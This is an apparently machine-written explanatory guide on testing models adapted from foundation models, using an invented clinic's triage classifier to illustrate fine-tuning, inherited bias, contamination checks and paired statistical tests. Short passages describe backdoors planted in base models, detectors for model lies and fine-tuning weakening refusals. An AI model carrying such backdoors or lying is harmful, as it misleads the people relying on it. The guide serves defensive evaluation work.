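# Assessing the Reliability of Models Adapted from Pre-trained Foundation Models

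## Pre-trained models, adaptation and what reliability means

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford coined the term in August 2021. It covers the large language models behind chatbots and models that work with images, video or sound. The most advanced ones each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most developers instead take a model that someone else trained (the base model) and fit it to their own task. They then have to find out whether the resulting adapted model is reliable, even though much of its behaviour comes from a training run they neither designed nor observed.

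### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first, general round of training. Most of today's language models are pre-trained to predict text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

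The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) traces the approach back to word2vec and GloVe, which gave each word one fixed list of numbers. ELMo made the list depend on the surrounding sentence. BERT and the GPT series then used self-attention, in which each token draws information from other tokens in the input. Self-attention made very large models feasible because it handles tokens in parallel during training, instead of one at a time as older recurrent networks did.

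The developer gets either a file of weights or a connection to a server that holds one. Each layer of the network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations or features. Many base models have had further training to follow instructions. "Base model" here means the model the developer starts from, with or without that extra training.

### Four ways to adapt a base model

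The way to adapt a pre-trained model with the least computation is to freeze the whole network and train a new output layer on its features. If the network's last layer produces 4,096 numbers per input, a binary classifier needs 4,096 weights and one constant. In an experiment on image models, *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) found that this method trained the fewest parameters, while full fine-tuning trained the most, about 88 million, and was the most accurate.

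Fine-tuning means further training of the base model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. In full fine-tuning every weight can change. The training program starts from the pre-trained weights and looks for new weights $\Phi$ that make the correct outputs in the dataset $\mathcal{Z}$ as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, and $t$ indexes the tokens of that output. The objective is the same as in pre-training, but the text is different. One drawback is that each task needs its own full copy of the model. Another is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new data does not exercise.

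LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, deals with the cost. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The developer sets the rank $r$ far below $d$ and $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) initializes $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ starts at zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base.

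A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so training adjusts 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit into so few numbers. In GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide, a rank of one or two was often enough. With rank 4 on two types of matrix, the file that stores the adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

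The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W_0$, so adaptation can change every one of the 16.8 million weights, though only in a coordinated way. This means the adapted model will not necessarily behave 99% like its base.

Prompting changes no weights at all. The developer writes instructions, perhaps with a few solved examples, and sends them along with every input. A base model with a fixed prompt of this kind counts as an adapted model too. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare these methods on several criteria. They rate prompting as cheap and easy to undo but mixed on reliability, because results vary with the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples. Full fine-tuning gives steadier gains on the target task, at the price of forgetting and unintended drift elsewhere. (A further method, steering, edits the activations while the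 model runs.)

Prompting is the main way to adapt models for deployed AI agents, in which a model carries out a task over several steps. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams during 2025. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without further training. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for some clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams complained that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the base model changed. Seventeen of the 20 relied on closed models. Teams that used open-weight models did so for reasons such as a heavy workload or rules against sharing sensitive data. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, so these proportions are rough.

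### An invented clinic

The clinic in this example is invented, as are all its numbers. Patients write to it through a web form, and the staff want urgent messages at the top of the queue. The messages are confidential, so the clinic uses an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, and keeps everything on its own machines. Nurses label several thousand old messages as urgent or not urgent. An engineer fine-tunes the model on most of them with LoRA and keeps 1,000 as held-out data, used only for testing. For each new message, the adapted model gives one of the two labels, with a probability.

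### Reliability as five properties

Yang and colleagues define reliability as a model's ability to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under difficult conditions. Pan and colleagues borrow an older engineering definition, the probability of failure-free operation for a given period in a given environment. Both are reasonable, but a developer cannot test either directly. It helps to split reliability into five properties that each need their own evidence.

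1. Accuracy on the intended inputs. On the messages that patients really send, the model gives the label that a competent nurse would give.
2. Stability under irrelevant changes. A typo, a different greeting or a reworded sentence leaves the label as it was.
3. Use of relevant evidence. The label depends on the symptoms, and not on a shortcut, some feature that merely happened to accompany urgency in the old messages.
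4. Calibration. Of the messages that the model rates 80% likely to be urgent, about 80% are urgent.
5. No harmful behaviour outside the task. The clinic's model is still a general language model underneath. If a patient asks it about doses, or someone pastes in hostile instructions, the reply does no damage.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A model that labels every message "not urgent" is perfectly stable but useless. One that is right nine times in ten and always reports 99% confidence is fairly accurate but badly calibrated, which matters if nurses read only the messages with low reported confidence. A model can also score highly on the 1,000 held-out messages and still lack the third property, because a shortcut that works in the training messages probably works in held-out messages from the same source.

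Current practice covers this list unevenly. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of those who answered the relevant question relied on people to check outputs. Of the 20 teams they also interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test cases with known answers.

### Three origins of failure

Once a failure turns up, the remedy depends on where it came from.

An adapted model's flaws sometimes come from its base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeating each combination with three random seeds. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when only the framing of the question changes. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data.

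One of these biases is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, which runs from −1 to 1, T5 scored −0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.50 afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues hypothesize that pre-training leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning makes visible. If they are right, a developer who tests only the base model can miss a bias that the adapted model inherits.

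In other cases the adaptation introduced the flaw. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used LoRA to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the identifier codes of biomedical terms. On one set of 800 terms, all of them in the training data, recall rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. On a second set, the model had known 43 codes beforehand but began getting some of them wrong during fine-tuning. Losses were more common among terms that were absent from the training data. The sample is small, but a test of only the newly taught facts would have missed these losses.

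A new setting can expose a flaw in an adapted model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small detectors on top of four frozen language models to recognise when a reply was a lie. The lies in the training data were ones the models had been instructed to tell. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, where guessing scores 0.5. The detectors averaged 0.99 on lies of the kind they were trained on. The same detectors averaged 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. Adding training data of the original kind usually made performance on the new kinds slightly worse.

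Exposure overlaps with the other two origins, since a flaw that a new setting exposes was already there. It is listed separately because the immediate fault is in the testing, which never covered that setting. Suppose the clinic's model fails on messages in Spanish, and the 1,000 test messages were all in English. The test set needs Spanish messages, whatever caused the failure. To look for the cause, the engineer can give the same Spanish messages to the base model with a plain prompt. If the base model also gets them wrong, the weakness was probably there before fine-tuning. If it gets them right, the fine-tuning may have caused the failure. Neither result is conclusive, because the prompt is itself an adaptation and may be a poor one.

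### What a developer can inspect

The checks a developer can run depend on how much of the model they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. For a developer, black-box access means seeing only text outputs, grey-box access means seeing some internal information (most often output probabilities), and white-box access means having the full weights.

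| Access | What the developer sees | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs only | Inputs and replies | Tests on held-out data, altered inputs, hand-written attacks, asking the model how confident it is |
| Output probabilities as well | The probability of each likely next token | The above, plus calibration from one call per input and shifts in confidence too small to change the label |
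| Full weights | Every weight, activation and gradient (how the output responds to small changes inside the model) | The above, plus explanations computed from the model's internals, stronger automated attacks, and comparison of its weights with those of the base |

Auditors can learn more from a model's text alone than one might expect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an audit, partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that the results are faithful only for the inputs auditors thought to try. They add that explanations built from inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable.

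Some checks are easier with output probabilities, and others nearly require them. Without them, a developer can send the same message many times and count the answers, but this is less efficient than reading a probability from a single pass, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out. Closed models offer them less and less. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the major models offered up to March 2026. OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for at most five with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models never had it. Many smaller hosts don't return probabilities either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 710 working endpoints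 on the marketplace OpenRouter, and 164 (23%) returned them. A clinic with two labels could usually manage with five tokens, but having no probabilities at all would be a real loss.

How useful a model's weights are depends on what is being assessed. Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average, access to the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger detectors. This is unsurprising, because the gap between groups is a property of the outputs. Access mattered more for lie detection, where 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.92 and 3,000 transcripts without any gave 0.90. Roughly the same reasoning applies to the five properties. Accuracy and stability concern the model's outputs, so they can largely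 be assessed from text with enough test cases. Whether the model relies on the relevant evidence is partly a question about its internals, so the weights are useful for assessing it.

The invented clinic holds the weights of both the adapted model and the base, so it can measure how much the fine-tuning contributed to a single answer. *TuCo* (2025) does this by using the pre-trained model alongside the fine-tuned one. A developer who fine-tunes a closed model through its provider's service can't do this, and may see only the model's text output. But even the clinic probably lacks the pre-training data, which the makers of open-weight models often don't release. It can look up every message it used for fine-tuning, but it has to infer what the model learned in pre-training from the model's behaviour.

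## Finding out what the base model passes on

The clinic has to choose a base model before fine-tuning, and some of what that model passes on will be hard to change afterwards. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists five things that an adapted model inherits: knowledge, the way text is split into tokens, associations and cultural defaults, hidden contents such as memorised training data, and licence terms. The clinic has something to find out about each of them.

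| What passes on | What the clinic should establish | Where it can look |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the base know the names of symptoms and drugs? | Questions with known answers |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text) | Does it break patients' other languages into many more pieces than English? | The tokenizer itself |
| Associations | Does it treat the same complaint differently for an old man and a young woman? | Paired questions |
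| Hidden contents | Could it reproduce private text, or react to a planted signal? | Mainly the model's origin, since tests catch only some cases |
| Licence | May a clinic use it for this purpose? | The licence |

The base model's knowledge matters because fine-tuning is a poor way to add more. According to *Inherited Weights*, fine-tuning mostly teaches format, and using it to add new facts makes a model more likely to fabricate information.

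### What the documents settle

The clinic can read the licence and try out the tokenizer in an afternoon. The other three items depend largely on the pre-training data. Even when a maker releases that data, there is too much to read. Recent open-weight models train on 15 trillion tokens or more, which would take a person about 95,000 years to read at 300 tokens a minute without stopping.

Even an exact statistical summary of the training data wouldn't be enough to predict what the base model will pass on either. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a visual marker to varying shares of the dog photographs in a training set. The more photographs carried the marker, the more strongly the original model reacted to it. But after the model was adapted to a new task, the strength of its reaction showed no clear relation to how common the marker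 had been.

Developers in the European Union have some legal claim to documentation about a base model. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers providers of general-purpose AI models, a legal category that includes most large foundation models. Providers must give developers who build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. An annex requires this information to include at least the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the architecture and number of parameters, the input and output formats, the licence, instructions for integration and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. These duties, still in force in late 2026, have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2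 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the documentation for an older base model may not exist yet.

There is an exception that matters to the clinic. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, it doesn't owe downstream developers this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. It still has to publish the training summary. A developer with full access to the weights may therefore have the weakest claim to an explanation of them. (Many open-weight licences restrict use, and those don't qualify for the exception.)

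A developer who modifies a model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The clinic's modification is far below this. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. If the clinic's base model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at about 2.4 × 10²³. Three passes over 5,000 messages of 200 tokens each take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. A modifier who did cross it would have to provide documentation only for the modification.

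### What fine-tuning reuses

Because documents leave many questions unanswered, it helps to know which parts of a base model survive adaptation. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) studied this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, using image networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned these networks on other photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays, and compared them with networks trained on the same tasks from random weights.

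Neyshabur and colleagues then cut the images for the new tasks into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks may leave an ear or a wheel intact, but one-pixel blocks destroy every shape and preserve only the overall mix of pixel values. If pre-training helped only by supplying shape detectors, its advantage should vanish as the blocks shrink. The advantage in accuracy did shrink for photographs and clip art, but not for sketches, and pre-trained networks kept learning quickly at block sizes where randomly initialized networks had slowed drastically. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning reuses visual features and also low-level statistics of the data that have nothing to do with what an image shows.

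They also compared finished networks with each other. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two copies fine-tuned separately on chest X-rays scored 0.82 in an early block of layers, while two networks trained from scratch scored 0.009. In the last block the scores were 0.16 and 0.04, so the later layers had specialised more. The fine-tuned copies also made similar mistakes. So if the clinic fine-tunes the same base twice and flags messages on which the two copies disagree, it will probably miss many errors that both copies inherited.

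How much of the base model survives adaptation depends partly on the amount of new data. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reports that transferred weights generally stay close to their starting values, and that adaptation changes earlier layers when there is more data.

### The dispute over inherited bias

A developer cannot tell from any of this whether an unwanted association in the base model will affect the adapted model's decisions. The results of three studies on this question, from 2022 and 2023, seem to conflict.

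Salman and colleagues start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a list of weights $w$. Let $y_i$ be the correct label, 0 or 1, and let $\sigma$ turn a score into a probability. For one training example, the gradient that determines the update is

$$\nabla \ell_w(x_i, y_i) = \left(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\right) x_i$$

This is always a multiple of $x_i$, so training can move $w$ only along directions that occur in the fine-tuning data. If a feature $v$ is orthogonal to every fine-tuning example, the classifier's sensitivity to it, $v^\top w$, never changes, and the adapted model keeps whatever the base had learned about $v$. Something similar happens in deep networks, though less exactly, because their features share weights. One ImageNet class is "chainlink fence". The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories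 that do not include fences. When they laid a chain-like pattern over the test images, the model's answers skewed towards one category, even if they had retrained every layer. A network trained on CIFAR-10 alone was unaffected.

They then tried to remove biases through the fine-tuning data. They added the planted marker at random across all the categories, so that it no longer predicted the category. This worked when they trained the whole network, but not when they trained only the last layer. In a second experiment, the base model had learned to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 images, in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. The fine-tuning set had 2,500 images of each combination of age and gender. The adapted model still relied on gender more than one that started from an unbiased base, whether or not the earlier layers were frozen.

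Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, came to nearly the opposite view with RoBERTa, an English language model. They fine-tuned it either to predict people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies or to spot toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they reduced the base's bias with a debiasing algorithm, added noise to its word representations, or replaced its weights with random ones. In most cases, these changes barely affected the fine-tuned model's bias. However strongly they debiased the base, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The fine-tuning data explained much more of the bias. A 10% rise in an occupation's share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct classifications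 for "she" to those for "he". Removing about as much bias from the base as their debiasing removed for nurses was associated with a 0.5% change in that ratio.

Another result from the same experiments points the other way. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay", from the toxicity training data. The pre-trained model's pattern of bias hardly changed (it had a 0.93 correlation with the original), but the pattern disappeared in a model with no pre-training. Without those comments in the fine-tuning data, the classifier presumably relied on what RoBERTa had learned from the web.

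In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) again worked with images and trained all layers. They built a deliberately biased base by teaching a network to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 attributes of faces from 1,024 images each. The result was more biased than with less biased bases for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven. With more images the difference disappeared, at around 512 for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

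Small changes to the data also helped. In one test, the researchers arranged the data so that women made up 20% of the faces with eye bags, then fine-tuned a popular pre-trained network on it. The false alarm rates for women and men differed by 0.46. Raising the share of women to 30% in the fine-tuning data alone cut the difference to 0.27 without affecting how well the model ranked faces. At 40%, the difference fell to 0.05, but the model performed slightly worse.

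Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. Frozen layers could explain the planted marker result but not the face experiment, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images. The bias more likely survived there because the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks were similar. The biased base model had already learned to judge age using gender as a clue, so fine-tuning it on age would have changed little. Wang and Russakovsky's base model had learned a different task from the ones they tested.

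Two other differences probably matter. Steed and colleagues used over a hundred times as many fine-tuning examples as Wang and Russakovsky did in their main comparison, so the base model had less influence on the results. The studies also measured different things. A test set can reveal a gap between groups only if it contains those groups, whereas Salman and colleagues added features that the new task's data never contained. A model can have no measurable gap on its test set and still make errors when a chain-like pattern is added.

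I would put most weight on the coverage of the fine-tuning data. That data tends to determine the adapted model's behavior where it has plenty of relevant examples, and the base model tends to determine it where the data has none. The face experiment shows that even balanced coverage is sometimes not enough.

### The same question in language models since 2025

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and nobody in these three studies adapted a model by prompting. Later work has filled both gaps.

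Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, repeated the central test of Steed and colleagues on three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA to predict employment, income and credit risk, and measured fairness between women and men in three ways. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons.

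Many of the gains were small. On the employment data, the gap between the rates at which Llama gave women and men positive predictions fell from 0.051 to 0.045. On the small credit dataset, the same gap grew from 0.050 to 0.118. Still, the gains contradict the earlier result. One plausible reason is that the removed bias, which was about money, was close to the tasks tested. Another is that the whole model was retrained, while the 2022 debiasing algorithm only adjusted word representations.

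Another way to isolate the base model's influence is to hold the adaptation constant. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using reward models, which score replies to guide the training of other models. They used LoRA to train pairs of reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on identical data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and with a third base model, Qwen, even 100,000 did not close it. The clinic has several thousand messages. They concern urgency rather than values, so the figure doesn't carry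 over directly, but it gives little reason to hope that a small dataset will remove the base model's influence.

Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction datasets between base models, and their results support this, though less decisively than their headline suggests. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separate ones, so neither grouping was tight. Grouping by base also scored higher for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

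Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so one would expect its biases to remain too. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. They measured how much more often each model chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", before and after adding a task prompt. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. Many earlier studies had found little connection between bias before and after adaptation, but they had mostly examined fine-tuned models of an older type, and often used different measures of bias at the two stages.

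A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but not necessarily by the same amount. In Llama 3 8B the average bias fell from 37% to 28% with a plain prompt, and in sentences with only one correct reading it fell from 28% to 7%. Prompts designed to remove bias had uneven effects. One cut Llama 3 8B's average to about 6% but left the pattern almost intact in Mistral and Falcon. A developer who finds a debiasing prompt that works on one base model therefore has to test it again before using it on another.

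Instruction training adds biases of its own. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), four of five pre-trained models changed their answers in response to a misleading cue, such as an answer suggested in the prompt, only 0.2–4% as often as their instruction-trained versions. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found a bias proportion of 17.8% in the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B and 35.8% after instruction training. The biases that survived a rewording of the question were more likely to match the answer the pre-trained model already preferred. The clinic should therefore test the exact version it plans to adapt, because results for a version from another stage of training may not hold.

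### Inherited defects

Some inherited problems resemble software bugs more than social bias. *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats defects in a pre-trained model like faults in a software library, which pass to any program that includes it. These defects include vulnerability to inputs subtly altered to cause errors, and backdoors, which are hidden reactions to a signal planted in training. Ordinary testing on held-out data won't find a backdoor, because no ordinary message contains the signal.

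*ReMoS* reduces inherited defects by keeping only the useful part of the base model. The method runs the base model on the developer's own data and records which parts of the network respond. It keeps the weights that matter for the new task and relearns the others from scratch. This removed 63–86% of inherited defects on image tasks and 40–61% on language tasks, and lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. The idea is sensible, but the models tested were much smaller. A clinic with a few thousand messages could hardly relearn a large share of 8 billion weights.

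The clinic can control where the file comes from. It should download the weights from the original publisher rather than an anonymous re-upload, and check that the file's digital fingerprint matches the published one. This rules out tampering after publication, but not a defect that was already there when the publisher released the model.

### Testing candidate bases

If the base model matters most where the fine-tuning data has few or no examples, the clinic should first look for those gaps. Suppose its 5,000 training messages include 60 that mention pregnancy, four in Spanish and none about a child under one. (This example and its numbers are invented.) An engineer and a nurse could write 50 messages for each gap, half of them urgent, and give them to two candidate base models with a plain prompt. If one model misses ten of the 25 urgent messages in Spanish and the other misses two, that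 is a good reason to prefer the second, even if they do equally well in English.

The wording of these messages should vary, since a weakness that appears in only one phrasing may come from the prompt. The clinic can also collect more examples to fill the gaps. Wang and Russakovsky tried this with an image model pre-trained mostly on pictures from richer regions. They fine-tuned it on 128 images and tested it on pictures of household objects from around the world. When the share of fine-tuning images from that more varied collection rose from 10% to 20%, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 21.7%. With the share at 10%, a base model pre-trained on more diverse pictures reached only 13.1%. This suggests that a few dozen more Spanish messages might help the clinic more than a better base model would.

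The clinic should keep the test messages and run them again after fine-tuning. The adapted model can fail even if the base model passed, because fine-tuning can bring out a latent bias or weaken something that used to work, such as the base model's refusals of harmful requests.

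## Measuring accuracy and confidence on held-out data

After the clinic has fine-tuned its chosen base model, the basic test is to run the fine-tuned model on the held-out messages and count the correct answers. Counting is easy, but much can go wrong beforehand and when interpreting the count.

### Building the held-out set

When setting aside 1,000 labelled messages for testing, the engineer should split the data by patient. A patient may write about the same chest pain on Monday and again on Wednesday, and a random draw, though simplest, could put one message in the training data and the other in the test data. The model could then label the test message correctly by matching it to the training message. For the same reason, the engineer should remove near-copies, such as repeat-prescription requests that share a template. Taking the test messages from the most recent months is better still,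 because the clinic will use the model on future messages.

The engineer also needs a separate validation set for choosing between versions of the model. Suppose 20 versions are all really 93% accurate and make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 messages, the highest-scoring one will score about 1.5 points too high on average, by luck. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it can still account for much of a small improvement.

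One overall score is not enough when the labels are unbalanced. If 100 of the 1,000 messages are urgent, a model that never labels a message urgent still gets 900 right. A model with 60 errors may have missed anywhere from zero to 60 urgent messages, so the clinic should count missed urgent messages separately from false alarms.

### Test items in the pre-training data

Held-out data must also be new to the base model. The clinic's messages are private and were never on the web, so they are very unlikely to be in anyone's pre-training data. Items from a public benchmark are more likely to be there. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the small open model OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on benchmark items with exact matches in its training data, although leakage may not explain the whole gap. Test items can also reappear in paraphrase, which *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*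 (2026) distinguishes from exact matches.

A developer without access to the training data has to look for signs of memorisation in the model. A common method is to prompt the model with the first part of a test item and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested this method on seven open-weight models and found both false positives and false negatives.

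The false alarms came mostly from short endings, which a model can often guess. When Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the first 60% of each problem in a mathematics benchmark, a loose matching rule flagged 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left and 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand also used competition problems that were mostly too recent for the models to have seen. Even exact matching flagged 8.6% of these when the models were given 80% of the text, but it flagged none when they were given 40% or 60%.

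Missed contamination is a bigger problem for adapted models. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems exactly. Anand tested a model that another developer had fine-tuned from it, and that model could complete only 2.6%. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from having seen the problems even though it can no longer recite them, but Anand says this is unproven. A developer should therefore run the completion test on the base model as well as the adapted one. Even then, a clean result is weak evidence that the model has not seen the problems, so writing new test items is safer.

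### Running both models on the same messages

In the invented clinic, the adapted model labels 940 of the 1,000 messages correctly. The base model, with a plain prompt, gets 920 right. Both numbers would have come out differently with another 1,000 messages, so each needs a confidence interval. The textbook formula for a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ items is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

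The 95% confidence interval for the adapted model's accuracy is 0.94 ± 0.015, or about 92.5% to 95.5%. If the clinic repeated the test many times with fresh messages from the same source, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

The formula is unreliable for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It fails completely when a model gets everything right: for 20 right answers out of 20 it gives an interval of 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$:

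$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 20 correct out of 20, this method gives a range of 84% to 100%, which is much more sensible. For 940 out of 1,000, it gives 92.4% to 95.3%, so at that size the choice of method hardly matters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found this method to be one of the two best for right-or-wrong scores.

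The base model's Wilson interval is 90.2% to 93.5%, which overlaps with the adapted model's. It would be a mistake to conclude that the two models may be equally good. Both labelled the same messages, and most of those messages say nothing about which model is better:

| | Base right | Base wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted right | 890 | 50 |
| Adapted wrong | 30 | 30 |

Only 80 messages separate the models. The adapted model is right on 50 of them and the base on 30. McNemar's test compares these two numbers, $b$ and $c$:

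$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-30)^2}{80} = 5.0$$

The p-value is about 0.025, meaning that if each model were equally likely to be the right one whenever they differ, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 40. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.08. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains that a paired test is more powerful because it controls for how hard each item is.

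Published versions of the test vary slightly. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring, a correction for small counts that would raise the clinic's p-value to 0.034. The library *evalci* (2026) also uses this correction, but switches to an exact calculation when the two models' results differ on fewer than 25 items.

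Unlike a p-value, the 95% interval for the difference shows how large the improvement might be. It runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so fine-tuning probably helped, but perhaps by very little. The fine-tuned model also got 30 messages wrong that the base model had labelled correctly. A nurse should read all 30, because one missed heart attack could outweigh many minor corrections. The 30 messages that both models got wrong should also be reread, since some of them may have the wrong label.

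These calculations assume independent messages. If one patient wrote 15 of them, the model's predictions for those 15 are likely to be right or wrong together, and the interval will be too narrow. Keeping one message per patient avoids the problem.

Comparing more than two models requires a further correction, because each extra comparison is another chance for a lucky result. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared its best model with several others on 1,664 questions about patients, using McNemar's test and the Holm correction. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the clinic's 0.025 were the smallest of five p-values, it would become 0.125, which is no longer convincing.

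### A subgroup of 60 messages

Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 messages come from patients over 80, and that the adapted model gets 48 of them right. Its accuracy on those messages is 80%, with a Wilson interval of about 68% to 88%. On the other 940 messages it gets 892 right, or 95%. Patients over 80 wrote 6% of the messages but account for 20% of the errors, which the overall score of 94% does not show.

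The interval's upper end is well below 95%, so the clinic can be fairly sure that the model does worse for these patients, but the interval is too wide to show how much worse. To estimate the accuracy to within about five points either way, the clinic would need about 250 messages from patients over 80. Labelling another 190 of these is probably a better use of the nurses' time than labelling 190 messages chosen at random.

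The clinic should choose its subgroups before it looks at the errors. Out of 20 subgroups with no real difference, about one will look significantly different at the usual 5% level. The gap here remains significant after a correction for 20 comparisons, but the gap for a subgroup with 54 right out of 60 would not.

### Equal scores can hide different models

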